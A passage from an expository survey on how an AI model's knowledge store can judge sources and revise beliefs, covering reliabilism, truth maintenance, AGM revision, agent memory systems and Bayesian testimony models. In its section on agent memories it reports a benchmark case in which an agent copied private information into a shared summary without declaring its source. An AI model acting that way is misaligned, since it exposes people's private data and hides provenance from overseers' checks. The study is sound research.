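Suppose a newspaper reports that the plant has moved. The newspaper has been right in 900 of 1,000 checked claims, its business desk in 57 of 60 and the reporter in 2 of 4. The formula gives just under 0.90 for the newspaper, 0.94 for the desk and 0.50 for the reporter, so whether the assistant admits the claim depends on which it treats as the source.

This is a version of the generality problem, which Goldman raised against his own theory. A process described so narrowly that it happens only once is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. He replied that people ordinarily think in terms of broad types of process, though he could not say exactly which. He also suggested that a process should count only if it can take in beliefs with any content. This would exclude believing whatever the Pope asserts. If the Pope were infallible, that process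 would be perfectly reliable, but Goldman thought it would still not justify the resulting beliefs.

That suggestion is awkward for source tests, because it seems to exclude processes as specific as "believe what the logistics desk says about addresses." "Believe sources whose checked records are good" is more general and fits the restriction better, and it describes what a store using track records does.

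A store can combine levels by using the business desk's record as a starting point for the reporter's score. If the starting point counts as much as ten reports, the reporter's score is (9.35 + 2) / (10 + 4), or 0.81. The score will depend more on the reporter's own work as more outcomes come in. The assistant can choose the starting point's weight by testing which value would have predicted past outcomes most accurately. Broader ratings take less work to maintain, which is one reason to rate whole publications, as Wikipedia's editors mostly do. A store can use any of these ratings without settling which process a philosopher should call the real one, because an admission rule only has to forecast well whether claims are correct.

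### Reliability without a reason to believe in it

Laurence BonJour, whose coherentist theory appeared in the previous section, imagined a man called Norman who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. This power leads Norman to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. Rabinowitz (2006) explains in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* that we intuitively deny that beliefs from clairvoyance are justified, which suggests that reliability is not enough to justify a belief.

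In a related case from Goldman's 1979 paper, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that these memories are not genuine. He goes on believing the memories anyway. To explain why he is not justified, Goldman adds a condition that a belief from a reliable process is unjustified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led them to give the belief up, such as taking proper account of evidence already in hand. This condition rules out Jones's belief as unjustified, but it rules out Norman's only if Norman should have asked himself how he could possibly know where the President was.

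An assistant that uses track records has a reason for its trust, which Norman lacks. Goldman makes a similar point about a world where wishful thinking happens to be reliable. If people there learned this from experience and relied on what they had learned, their beliefs would clearly be justified. Norman would have a good reason to believe his visions if he had written down 50 of them and found that 48 were true. The objection is therefore stronger against reliabilism as a theory of justification than against track records as an admission test. However, the test refuses true claims from reliable sources whose records nobody has checked.

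### New sources and rare mistakes

A source with no record scores 0.5, too low for the freight booking. If the assistant refuses all its claims, it may never find out whether they were true, and the source can remain without a record. The assistant can instead keep the claims out of the store while it waits for the outcomes, or ask someone with a good record. A cruder solution is to trust sources by type, such as by treating a signed-in employee differently from an unknown web page.

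The starting score also lets a source escape a bad record by changing its name. A source with 2 right out of 10 scores 0.25, but under a new name it would start again at 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail warn that dishonest traders can erase bad feedback this way. One remedy is to start newcomers at the score that earlier newcomers turned out to deserve, which may be well below 0.5.

Even a good record can mislead if the source earned it in different circumstances. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other favourably and making some honest sales first. Giving more weight to feedback from expensive transactions makes it harder to build a reputation on trivial ones.

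Honest sources also make mistakes. If the assistant admits everything the logistics desk sends, it admits every false notice, so its false-admission rate for that desk is 100%, even though only about 4% of the notices are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, which concerns situations close to the one at hand. A track record measures global reliability, but the assistant needs to judge a particular notice.

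Reliabilists reply that we cannot learn anything from others without occasionally accepting errors. The costs in the freight example support this reply. At 96% reliability, admitting a notice costs €360 on average and refusing it costs €960, although asking for confirmation costs less than either.

Small error rates also add up when a conclusion depends on several claims. If each of ten claims has a 96% chance of being true and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only 66%. Goldman acknowledges in a footnote that a series of fairly reliable processes can be very unreliable as a whole. He answers that the ordinary idea of justification took shape without anyone noticing this. That may be good enough for a theory of how people use the word "justified", but a store that combines many claims must track the accumulated risk.

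### Language models as sources

Assistants often receive claims from other language models. Hila argues that these models meet the reliabilist standard but not the stricter standard of reflective knowledge, which requires good reasons for a true belief and an awareness that one's way of forming it is reliable. An engineer can use the Pythagorean theorem on trust, but only someone who understands a proof of it knows it reflectively. Hila says that language models reliably transmit conclusions people have already reasoned through, but that they have no access to the reasons, cannot evaluate evidence for themselves and are only as good as their training data.

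If this is right, a model can still serve as a source. A thermometer has no reasons for its readings, yet people trust it once they have checked it. Hila accepts that people must rely on much they cannot verify themselves, as commuters do when they cross a bridge, as long as they keep evaluating their sources. A knowledge store would therefore count a model's correct and incorrect claims by subject, as it would for the logistics desk.

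When a model passes on information from other sources, its record should count errors in those sources as well as its own. Suppose a model summarizes suppliers' web pages accurately 98% of the time, but only 70% of the pages are up to date. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 69% of its summaries will be both accurate and current. Comparing the summaries with the pages would give the model an excellent record but miss most of the false claims. This comparison measures only what Goldman calls conditional reliability, so the assistant also needs to check the model's claims against outcomes.

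Current models do more than transmit information from their training data, however. A model can find a proof that no person has worked out, or look up an address in a business register. A store can then rely partly on a source that is better tested than the model, such as the program that checked the proof or the register that supplied the address.

The generality problem also arises for models, because developers replace them often and the same model may be more or less accurate with different instructions or documents. If every new version starts without a record, the assistant will always be judging sources with no history. If a version inherits its predecessor's full record, that record may misstate the new version's accuracy. A reasonable compromise is to start from the old record but give it limited weight, as with the newspaper reporter.

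A model's lack of reflective knowledge matters most when the assistant is checking whether a particular answer is wrong. A clerk at the logistics desk can explain that the new address came from a signed lease, which the assistant can ask to see. A model may give an equally plausible explanation that is unrelated to how it produced the address, so the assistant should ask for the lease itself.

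## Keeping the reasons for each belief so that it can be withdrawn

An assistant that asks for the lease can also store it with the address, as a reason for believing the address. If the lease turns out to be forged, the assistant can find everything that depended on it and withdraw whatever has no other support. On this view, the assistant can be less strict about what it admits to the store, because it can undo mistakes.

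In the freight example, where admitting a false report cost €9,000 and refusing a true one €1,000, the assistant had to be more than 90% sure of a move. If it withdrew 80% of false reports before anyone shipped goods, a false report would cost €1,800 on average, and the threshold would fall to about 64%. A new source with two correct notices out of two, whose estimated reliability is 75%, would then pass. But the saving depends on catching errors in time, which takes more than keeping reasons.

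### Truth maintenance systems

In *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) described a program that attaches justifications to facts and uses them to decide which facts to believe. He published a fuller account in 1979 and a simplified formal version in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992).

The program stores nodes, which usually stand for claims, and marks each one *in* (believed) or *out* (not believed). A claim that is out need not be false, since the program may have no reason to believe it. Each reason has an in-list, an out-list and a consequent, which is the claim it supports. The reason is valid when every claim on its in-list is in and every claim on its out-list is out. If only the out-list is empty, the reason works like an ordinary step in an argument. If the out-list contains any claims, the consequent is an assumption, which the program can hold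 until one of those claims comes in. If both lists are empty, the consequent is a premise.

Suppose the assistant has two notices from the logistics desk, one about the move and one about the loading dock's hours, and a signed lease for the Tallinn building from the landlord. It assumes the desk's messages are genuine unless it learns that someone is forging them. Then the firm's security team reports that someone is forging them.

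| Claim | What supports it | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is forging the desk's messages | The security team's report | out | in |
| The desk's messages are genuine | Assumed unless someone is forging them | in | out |
| The plant is in Tallinn | (1) The notice of the move, if the desk's messages are genuine; (2) the lease | in | in |
| Deliveries take four days | The plant is in Tallinn | in | in |
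| The dock closes at 15:00 | The notice about the dock, if the desk's messages are genuine | in | out |
| The truck must leave by 06:00 | The dock closes at 15:00 | in | out |

The assistant withdraws the dock hours, which have lost their only support, and the truck's departure time, which depends on them. It keeps the Tallinn address because the lease also supports it. If the security team later retracts its report, the assistant restores the withdrawn beliefs without having to work them out again, because it kept the reasons for them.

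Doyle requires every belief to have grounded support, meaning an argument that starts from premises or assumptions and never uses a claim to support itself. Suppose the assistant prints Tallinn on its shipping labels because it believes the plant is there, and later counts the labels as evidence for the address. If the notice and the lease both prove false, Doyle's program withdraws the address, even though the address and the labels still support each other. A coherence test might keep the address, because mutual support adds to coherence. Doyle's system can still keep a coherent set of false beliefs if they rest on a forged premise.

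Grounded support does not always determine what to believe. If the assistant assumes the address is in Riga unless it believes it is in Tallinn, and assumes Tallinn unless it believes Riga, it can accept either address but not both. Doyle's program is designed to change as few beliefs as possible when its reasons change, so it would tend to keep the address it already had.

### Supported beliefs can still conflict

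A truth maintenance system keeps beliefs supported by reasons, but supported beliefs can still contradict each other. The program has no access to what its nodes mean, so "the plant is in Riga" and "the plant is in Tallinn" can both be "in" (believed) if each has a valid reason. Doyle therefore calls it a misrepresentation to say, as people often do, that these systems keep beliefs consistent. Doyle (1983) had already begun to write of "reason maintenance systems", which he called a less deceptive name.

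The program can resolve a conflict only after the rest of the system marks the two claims as contradictory. A procedure called dependency-directed backtracking then traces the reasons for both claims back to the assumptions behind them. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, gives the example of a store of 100 assertions in which adding one more reveals a contradiction. An older method removes the 100th assertion and tries again, then the 99th, and so on until the contradiction disappears. With recorded reasons, the program can go directly to the few assertions that could be responsible.

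Suppose the Riga address depends on the assumption that the supplier's web page is up to date, and the Tallinn address on the assumption that the desk's messages are genuine. The procedure chooses one of these assumptions and defeats it by adding a reason to believe something on that assumption's out-list, such as "the web page is out of date". It never removes a premise, so if the conflict comes from premises alone, both addresses stay in.

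The procedure can find the suspects, but choosing between them is harder. Shapiro describes one system that shows the user all the suspects and another that lets the user rank claims by importance in advance. The assistant could rank the suspects by track record and give up the web page because the desk has been right more often, but it would have to get those records from outside the stored reasons.

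Long chains of reasons can be slow to follow, and some contain loops. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system (1986) instead labels each claim with every set of assumptions under which it holds. If the assistant also treats the lease's authenticity as an assumption, the Tallinn address has two sets, {desk genuine} and {lease genuine}, while the dock hours have only {desk genuine}. A freight price that depends on both the address and the carrier's price list has {desk genuine, price list current} and {lease genuine, price list current}. The system accepts a claim if it currently accepts every assumption in at least one of the claim's sets. To find which claims would still hold if the desk were unreliable, it drops the "desk genuine" assumption and checks the labels. When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system can record that set and block any larger set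 that contains it.

These labels let a store compare several views of the world without rebuilding its beliefs each time, but they can become very long. A claim that needs ten others, each with two independent supports, can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets in its label. As Shapiro notes, the labels also omit the intermediate steps, so the assistant would still need ordinary reasons to explain to an employee why the truck has to leave at six.

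### Revising beliefs without recorded reasons

AGM, the best-known formal theory of belief change, does not record the reasons for beliefs. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, often together with everything that follows from them. Expansion adds a sentence. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from what is left. Revision adds a sentence and keeps the set consistent. To revise the set with "the plant is in Tallinn", one can first use contraction to remove "the plant is not in Tallinn" and then add the new sentence.

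AGM requires each change to be as small as possible, but that often leaves a choice. If the assistant believes that the plant is in Riga and that deliveries take two days, and then learns that these aren't both true, it can give up either one. AGM settles such cases by ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, which is how much one would resist giving them up, and dropping the less entrenched ones first. The ranking must follow logical implication, so "the plant is in Tallinn" cannot be more entrenched than "the plant is in Estonia", because anyone who gives up the second belief has to give up the first too. Entrenchment gives a precise form to Quine's advice to disturb existing beliefs as little as possible.

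Entrenchment does not protect old beliefs against a new claim, however. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* explains that AGM requires the beliefs after a revision to include the new sentence. If the assistant revises its store with a forged claim that the plant is in Tallinn, Tallinn replaces Riga, however entrenched Riga was, and a second forgery could then replace Tallinn with Vilnius. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) lists this deference to new information among the criticisms of the theory, along with its lack of any way to mark where a belief came from. Standard AGM revision therefore has no admission test, since it describes how to make room for a claim that the assistant has already decided to accept.

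In 2001 Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues added such a test, in what they called credibility-limited revision. It uses a set *C* of credible claims. If *K* is the current set of beliefs and *A* is the new claim, the result is

*K* revised by *A*, if *A* is in *C*; otherwise *K*, unchanged.

The formal theory restricts what *C* can look like but does not specify which claims an assistant should put in it. One condition is that whatever follows from a credible claim must also be credible, so if the Tallinn claim is credible, the Estonia claim is too. An assistant could use coherence to fill *C*, by excluding any claim that conflicts with a protected core of beliefs. It could also use source reliability, but then it would need a different *C* for each sender, because with a single set a claim is either credible from every sender or from none.

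A probability threshold fits less well because it can break another condition that Hansson and colleagues studied: if "*A* or *B*" is credible, then at least one of *A* and *B* must be credible by itself. Suppose the assistant is 92% sure that the plant has moved to either Tallinn or Tartu but thinks each town equally likely, at 46%. With a threshold of 90%, it would break the condition by accepting that the plant is in one of the two towns without accepting either town individually, though that seems sensible.

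### Are reasons worth keeping?

Gärdenfors argued in 1990 against keeping the reasons for each belief, and Doyle's 1992 paper replies to him and to the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Both critics cited psychology experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed something and often went on believing it after the original evidence had been discredited. Doyle answered that a useful program need not reason as people do. An assistant that still believed the dock hours after hearing about the forger would be behaving like many people, but the firm would be better off with one that dropped the belief.

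Harman also held that people are justified in keeping a belief until they have a special reason to give it up. Doyle showed that a truth maintenance system can follow this principle too, by giving each new belief an extra reason with an empty in-list and the statement "someone has directly challenged this" on its out-list. The belief then survives the loss of its original evidence. This would often be a bad policy for a knowledge store, since the dock hours would stay until someone questioned them specifically.

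The dispute about how much work this takes matters more for a program. Gärdenfors thought it "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", with little benefit because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors had not compared the work required by the two approaches. If no reason has anything on its out-list, update time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs. With assumptions, it can grow exponentially in the worst case, but so can revision time with a fixed entrenchment ranking. The ranking would also have to change as new reasons arrived. Doyle could not calculate precisely how much work that would take, but he argued that updating a ranking containing all the information in the reasons would take about as much work as updating the reasons themselves.

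Gärdenfors's subtlest argument was that the entrenchment ranking might make it unnecessary to store reasons separately. In his example, Oscar wears his hat when it rains. If rain is his only reason, giving up the belief that it is raining also means giving up the belief that he is wearing his hat. If he wears it whatever the weather, the second belief stays. The ranking determines whether the second belief is given up, so one can tell from it whether rain was the reason. Doyle replied that the best available definition of a reason in these terms fails when a belief has two independent reasons. Removing either one leaves the belief in place, so neither counts as a reason. The Tallinn address has two such reasons, the notice and the lease.

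Doyle concluded that the two approaches had more in common than their supporters thought, and he left open whether either could fully reproduce the other. For a knowledge store, his case for recording reasons seems stronger. Storing links takes few resources, and a single discovery about a source, such as that a forger had been writing in the logistics desk's name for months, can undermine dozens of claims.

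### Reasons in agent memories

Doyle's program received its reasons from the system that drew the conclusions. Agents built on language models keep many of their memories in ordinary language, often with no record of which message led to which note. *PACMI* applies truth maintenance to such memories, but its benchmark already includes the links between them. *PACMI* also distinguishes withdrawing a claim from deleting it, because Riga is still the right answer if an employee asks where the plant was in January. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a language model extracts the reasons from dialogue, but it sees only part of the store at a time and could miss a link to the rest.

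Getting the links right is harder than following them. In *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a program with the correct links found every claim that a retraction affected, including indirect ones, and each search took less than a microsecond in conversations of up to 2,000 turns.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, designed a memory that keeps each new record provisional until it passes a series of checks, and only then treats it as a belief. Each record carries its source, a weight for that source's authority, links to the records it came from, the period for which it holds and the writer's confidence. The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source's authority is 0.9 or more. If two records conflict, the one from the source with more authority normally wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user. A write fails, whatever its authority, if a rival record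 entered the store while it was pending. MemTX also blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while provisional records could affect them.

When someone revokes a record, MemTX follows its links forward, revokes the beliefs that came from it, and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. It also logs which actions need reversing, but if a refund can't be recovered, it can only note that. This repair is less selective than Doyle's because, under the published rules, it removes every belief derived from a revoked record. If the Tallinn record has links to both the notice and the lease, revoking the notice removes the Tallinn record even though the lease still supports it.

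Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 cases covering six kinds of memory failure, including 30 harmless cases to catch systems that refuse too much. MemTX completed 76% to 96% of the cases, depending on which of five language models it used. It beat all eight rival systems with four of the models and roughly tied the best of them with the fifth, GPT-5.5. In 24 simulated refund tasks, MemTX caused no harmful refunds with any model, while the rival that roughly tied it on GPT-5.5 had a 25% harm rate with that model. Removing the forward repair lowered MemTX's success on the main test by about 11 percentage points. The results are strong, but Li and colleagues built the cases around the failures that MemTX is meant to prevent.

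A harder set of 56 cases included some in which an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every system failed every case of this kind with every model. When GPT-5.5 ran the agent, the agent copied the information without declaring its source, so MemTX had no link to check.

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a memory system whose design starts from AGM. Kumiho never overwrites a record. Each change creates a new version linked to the old one, and a movable tag marks the current version. If the Tallinn message proves false, moving the tag back restores Riga immediately, and the history still shows what the assistant believed in March. Other links record what each conclusion depends on, so Kumiho can list the conclusions that a bad claim may have affected, but the agent must decide which ones to change.

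Park proves that Kumiho meets AGM's basic requirements. One of these is that revision always accepts the new claim, so Kumiho too has no admission test. Its guarantee of consistency is also limited, because the proof treats simple stored facts as logically independent. A record that gives the plant's location as Tallinn therefore does not formally contradict one that gives the delivery address as Riga, and the agent has to notice such conflicts itself.

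Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's automated checks, which shows that the program follows its own rules. It also answered 93.3% of 401 questions correctly on LoCoMo-Plus, which tests whether an agent remembers relevant facts that a question does not directly mention. When the benchmark's developers repeated the test, they got a figure in the mid-80s. Neither result measures how many false claims enter the store, or how much of their damage a rollback repairs.

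Some beliefs become outdated when no one has recorded what they depend on. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a saved train recommendation that becomes useless when the destination changes, although no later message mentions the train. They studied agents that leave a shared project and return after their teammates have changed it. TRACE saves a checkpoint when the agent leaves and compares it with a log of later changes when the agent returns. One step looks for changes that might undermine a saved item, and another judges whether they do. Items that survive both steps must also pass checks on authorization, date, relevance and provenance before the agent can use them. Rejected items can stay in an archive for later audits.

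On a benchmark of such unannounced changes, TRACE scored 52%, 89% and 54% with three language models. Xiong and colleagues' own version of MemTX scored 30%, 62% and 27%, probably because links between records help little when the relevant one is missing. Without its search for undermined items, TRACE lost about 26 points with the first model. TRACE had no consistent advantage on another benchmark, where new facts explicitly replaced old ones. It also did worse after long absences. In one comparison, its accuracy fell from 73% in the early group to 43% in the late group.

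A method called CUPMem did better by updating the whole store as new information came in. In a smaller comparison with one model, it scored 81% and TRACE scored 59%, though CUPMem processed about four times as much text. CUPMem did its checking when it wrote to memory, so its higher score is evidence against admitting claims freely and relying on later repair.

Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE's provenance check does not certify that a source's statement is true. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports the same limit for links between an agent's lessons and the past tasks they came from. In the dock example, the forged notice had a valid reason on file until the security team reported the forger, and nothing in the stored reasons would have prompted anyone to look for a forger. MemTX could have rejected the notice if the desk had a low authority weight, but that weight has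 to come from outside the record's chain of reasons. The assistant can use the stored reasons to work out what to withdraw once it stops trusting the desk, but not to decide whether it should stop trusting the desk.

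## Estimating the claim and its source together

An implausible message from the logistics desk can be a reason to stop trusting the desk. If a notice announced that the plant had moved to Antarctica, the assistant should doubt the sender rather than change the address. A notice of a surprising but plausible move should make the assistant consider the move somewhat more likely and the desk somewhat less trustworthy. Bayesian models of testimony calculate the two changes together.

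The idea is older than the mathematics and appears in Hume's *Of Miracles*. Hume argued that we trust witnesses because we have found that reports usually match the facts. But we also know from experience which events are rare. When a good witness reports a very rare event, these two kinds of evidence conflict, and each weakens the other. Hume quotes a Roman proverb: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato." If someone claims to have seen a dead man return to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the event happened or that the speaker is lying or mistaken. This rule can lead a careful person to reject a truth. Hume thought that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost had "reasoned justly", because nothing in his experience resembled frost.

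### A source that is either reliable or guessing

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann turned this kind of reasoning into formulas in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one produces reports that have no connection with the truth, as if it were flipping a coin. The hearer doesn't know which kind of source it is dealing with. Three numbers describe the situation before a report arrives:

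- *h* is the probability that the claim is true.
- *r* is the probability that the source is reliable, which the literature calls trust.
- *a* is the probability that an unreliable source would make this report, whether or not the claim is true.

When the source reports that the claim is true, the new values are

new belief in the claim = *h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / (*h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a*)

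new trust in the source = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*).

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.30 chance that the plant has moved to Tallinn. A contact at the supplier, who it thinks has a 0.60 chance of being reliable, reports the move. An unreliable contact would report a move half the time, whether or not it had happened. There are three possibilities: the plant has moved and the contact is reliable (0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18), the plant has moved and the contact is unreliable (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.06), or the plant has not moved and the contact is unreliable (0.70 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.14). These add up to 0.38. The claim is true in the first two cases, so belief in the move rises to 0.24/0.38, or 0.63. Hume's question amounts to comparing the probability of a true report, 0.24, with that of a false one, 0.14. The contact is reliable only in the first case, so trust in the contact falls to 0.18/0.38,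 or 0.47.

| What the assistant has received | Belief in the move | Trust in the first contact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| One report of the move | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| The same report, forwarded by someone else | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| A report from a second, independent contact | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| A report from a third, independent contact | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The table assumes that the assistant starts with a trust of 0.60 in every contact. Trust in the first contact recovers, although that person has sent nothing more, because the other reports have made the surprising claim likely. A forwarded copy changes nothing, like the copied newsletter report in the first section.

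Trust falls when *h* is smaller than *a*, that is, when the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable source is to make it. Setting *a* to 0.5 suits a yes-or-no question. If the assistant had asked where the plant was, and an unreliable contact would have picked one of 50 towns at random, *a* would be 0.02. A single report would then raise belief to 0.97 and trust to 0.96. But a forger who wants the goods sent to Tallinn will always name Tallinn, so *a* is 1. Belief then rises only to 0.52, and trust falls to 0.31. The assistant therefore needs some idea of how its unreliable sources go wrong.

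In this example, a second message from the same contact raises belief less than a message from a new contact, to 0.75 rather than 0.87, if an unreliable contact flips a fresh coin each time. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* shows that the order can reverse when a source is probably unreliable but would rarely make such a report by chance, because its consistency is then strong evidence that it isn't guessing. The paper also describes cases where more agreement makes a hypothesis less likely. Suppose a supplier's chatbot is probably an unreliable one that says yes to almost everything. If it confirms one weak sign of a move and then another, the second yes mainly suggests that it would have said yes to any question. This result is related to, but milder than, the impossibility theorems about coherence and truth covered in the next section.

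### When the store is already wrong

Now suppose that the plant has moved, but the old web page has left the assistant 90% sure that it hasn't. The same contact truthfully reports the move. The assistant's belief that the plant has moved rises only from 0.10 to 0.31, and its trust in the contact falls from 0.60 to 0.23. If the contact had wrongly said that the plant was still in Riga, trust would have risen to 0.73.

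The calculation is correct. Given what the assistant believed, a mistaken contact was the better explanation, as it was for Hume's prince. Enough independent evidence can still correct the store. Each truthful report from a new contact multiplies the odds of a move by four, so four of them raise its probability to 0.97. Meanwhile, the assistant's misplaced distrust can affect its beliefs about other subjects. If the distrusted contact next reports a change in the dock's hours, which the assistant considers as likely as not, the report raises the probability of that change to 0.62, rather than the 0.80 it would have reached at the original level of trust.

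Rating sources this way therefore partly tests whether their claims agree with what is already in the store. Sources that agree get high ratings, and those ratings then strengthen the beliefs they agreed with.

### Sources with degrees of reliability

Erik Olsson's model, published in 2011 and developed with Staffan Angere, drops the assumption that a source is either perfect or guessing. A source has some chance *x* of reporting correctly, which can be anywhere from 1 (always right) through 0.5 (guessing) to 0 (always wrong). The hearer's trust is a curve τ(*x*) that gives the relative probability of each value of *x*, and *M* is the average of that curve. If *P* is the probability of the claim before the source reports it as true, then

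new belief in the claim = *MP* / [*MP* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *P*)]

new τ(*x*) = τ(*x*) × [*xP* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *P*)] / [*MP* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *P*)].

The second formula gives more weight to the values of *x* that made the report likely. If trust starts as a sloping curve with an average of 0.67, a report of the claim with the 0.30 prior raises belief in it to 0.46 and lowers average trust to 0.62. The drop is smaller than in Bovens and Hartmann's model because one surprising report is weak evidence about how often a source is right.

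*Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson, 2014) shows that a report always raises trust if the hearer already considered it more likely than not, and always lowers trust if the hearer considered it unlikely. It also shows that when average trust falls below 0.5, the hearer takes the source's reports as evidence for the opposite. With average trust at 0.4, a report of the move would lower belief in it from 0.30 to 0.22.

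The model assumes that different sources report independently, which Vallinder and Olsson admit becomes less realistic as people talk to one another. It also counts each repetition of a message as new evidence. Vallinder and Olsson suggest interpreting each message as a claim to have found a new, independent reason. That might work for scientists exchanging results, but an assistant that treated forwarded emails this way would become almost certain of anything people forwarded often enough.

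### People judge sources in a similar way

In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) tested the dip and recovery in trust in two experiments with 100 people each. Participants estimated the chance that the UK stock market would crash within six months and the reliability of economists. In the first experiment, their average answers were 0.32 and 0.60, close to the starting values in the worked example. After they read that an economist was completely certain of a crash, their belief in a crash rose and their trust in the economist fell. That trust recovered after two more economists agreed. Participants already thought it likely that Norway's salmon population would grow, and their trust in the biologists who predicted this changed little.

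The participants then learned that all three experts had attended the same school. Belief in the crash and trust in the economists dropped sharply if the school was known for sloppy teaching, and less if it had an excellent reputation. In the second experiment, learning that the experts had attended the same school lowered both estimates even though participants weren't told whether it was good or bad. Participants who heard that the experts had gone to different schools showed no such drop in belief. People were therefore sensitive to independence, though the experiments tested only whether their estimates moved in the direction the model predicts.

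Collins and colleagues studied shorter exchanges. In one, a nurse recommends treating a severe cough with either plenty to drink or, unexpectedly, valium. Expected claims raised the source's rating by about 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.1. In a repeat with different participants, the rise reappeared, but the fall was too small to distinguish from zero. In another experiment, with 416 people, the researchers never mentioned reliability. Participants found a neutral second claim from the same source 0.64 points more convincing if the first claim had been an expected one.

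A claim became less convincing when an unreliable source endorsed it in both experiments that tested this effect. This fits Olsson's model, in which a source can count as evidence against what it says, but not Bovens and Hartmann's, in which a source is at worst uninformative. Collins and colleagues point out that participants did not know whether the unexpected claims were false and were judging the sources by a "likely track record". An AI store can do this with every message it receives, although real track records are much scarcer.

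### Does it make beliefs more accurate?

Expectation-based updating means estimating a source's reliability from how well its reports match current beliefs. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) used simulations to test whether this helps agents reach the truth.

In each run, an agent received ten reports about one claim from one source. Every report had the same chance of being correct. The researchers varied both this chance and how often the claim was true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. One agent used Olsson's rule, and another used Bovens and Hartmann's rule, applied one report at a time. A third kept its trust fixed at 0.66, and a fourth was given the source's true accuracy. Each agent started with a belief of 0.5 in the claim, and its score was the squared difference between its final belief and the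 truth.

The two agents that updated their trust in the source performed about equally well, and hardly better than the agent that kept its trust fixed. In a related paper, *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) note that the Olsson agent had even done slightly worse with good sources.

Arithmetic explains part of this. For an agent with trust fixed at two-thirds, each report in favour of the claim doubles the odds and each report against it halves them. If eight out of ten reports favour the claim, the odds are 64 to 1, or about 98%, so a better estimate of the source's accuracy can improve the result only a little. The updating agents also have no outside information. They can only observe whether the reports agree with one another and with a belief based on earlier reports from the same source.

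The problem is clearest with a systematic liar. Ten identical reports could come from a source that is always wrong or from one that is always right. An Olsson agent that starts with a belief of 0.5 and average trust of 0.67 will be 80% sure of the falsehood after two lies, and its trust will have risen to 0.70. The model can represent a liar, but an agent that starts with some trust cannot discover one from consistent lies. Starting with average trust at 0.5 does not help, because the agent then learns nothing from any report. Starting lower would make it treat honest sources as liars.

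Merdes and colleagues repeated the simulation but gave the agents a background rate, the share of runs in which the claim was true, and this helped somewhat. When the rate was close to 0 or 1, the Olsson agent's trust came close to the source's real accuracy, and it handled sources that were usually wrong better than the other agents did. Its beliefs about the claim improved much less. At these extremes it relied so heavily on the background rate that it nearly ignored the reports, and with very reliable sources it did worse than it had without the rate. A firm could supply such a rate, such as the share of suppliers that move in a year, but an assistant given a low rate will also tend to dismiss contacts who report real moves.

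### Why the order of reports matters

Updating one report at a time creates another problem. Suppose a contact first reports the move and later says it never happened. The assistant again starts with a belief of 0.30 and trust of 0.60 and uses Bovens and Hartmann's formulas.

| How the assistant handles the two messages | Belief in the move | Trust in the contact |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, report first and denial second | 0.38 | 0.40 |
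| Step by step, denial first and report second | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Both messages together | 0.30 | 0 |

The last row is correct on the model's assumptions. In the model, a reliable source never makes a mistake, so a contact who contradicts himself must be guessing, and his messages are worthless as evidence. The step-by-step method misses this because, after the first message, the assistant saves 0.63 and 0.47 as separate facts and keeps no record that the contact can be reliable only if the plant has moved.

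Olsson's model, as researchers have usually applied it, also works step by step, and its results depend on the order of messages. To avoid this, the assistant would have to keep every message and recalculate from its original estimates whenever a new one arrived. Merdes and colleagues object that trust is then not really learned, because the initial trust determines how much all the reports on a claim count, and its influence does not fade as more reports come in. This objection is strongest when a source reports on only one claim. With many claims, a joint calculation can use evidence about a source's reliability from one claim to weigh its report on another. The truth-discovery algorithms used with knowledge graphs do roughly this.

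Communication can make the errors worse. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated groups of 50 agents that received evidence about a true claim and exchanged opinions. When the evidence was correct 66% of the time, agents that updated their trust in one another approached the truth fastest at first. Communicating agents with fixed trust later overtook them. Some of the trust-updating groups had split into lasting camps, each treating the other's reports as evidence for the opposite view. AI agents that share a memory and rate one another by agreement could split in the same way.

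### Using known outcomes instead

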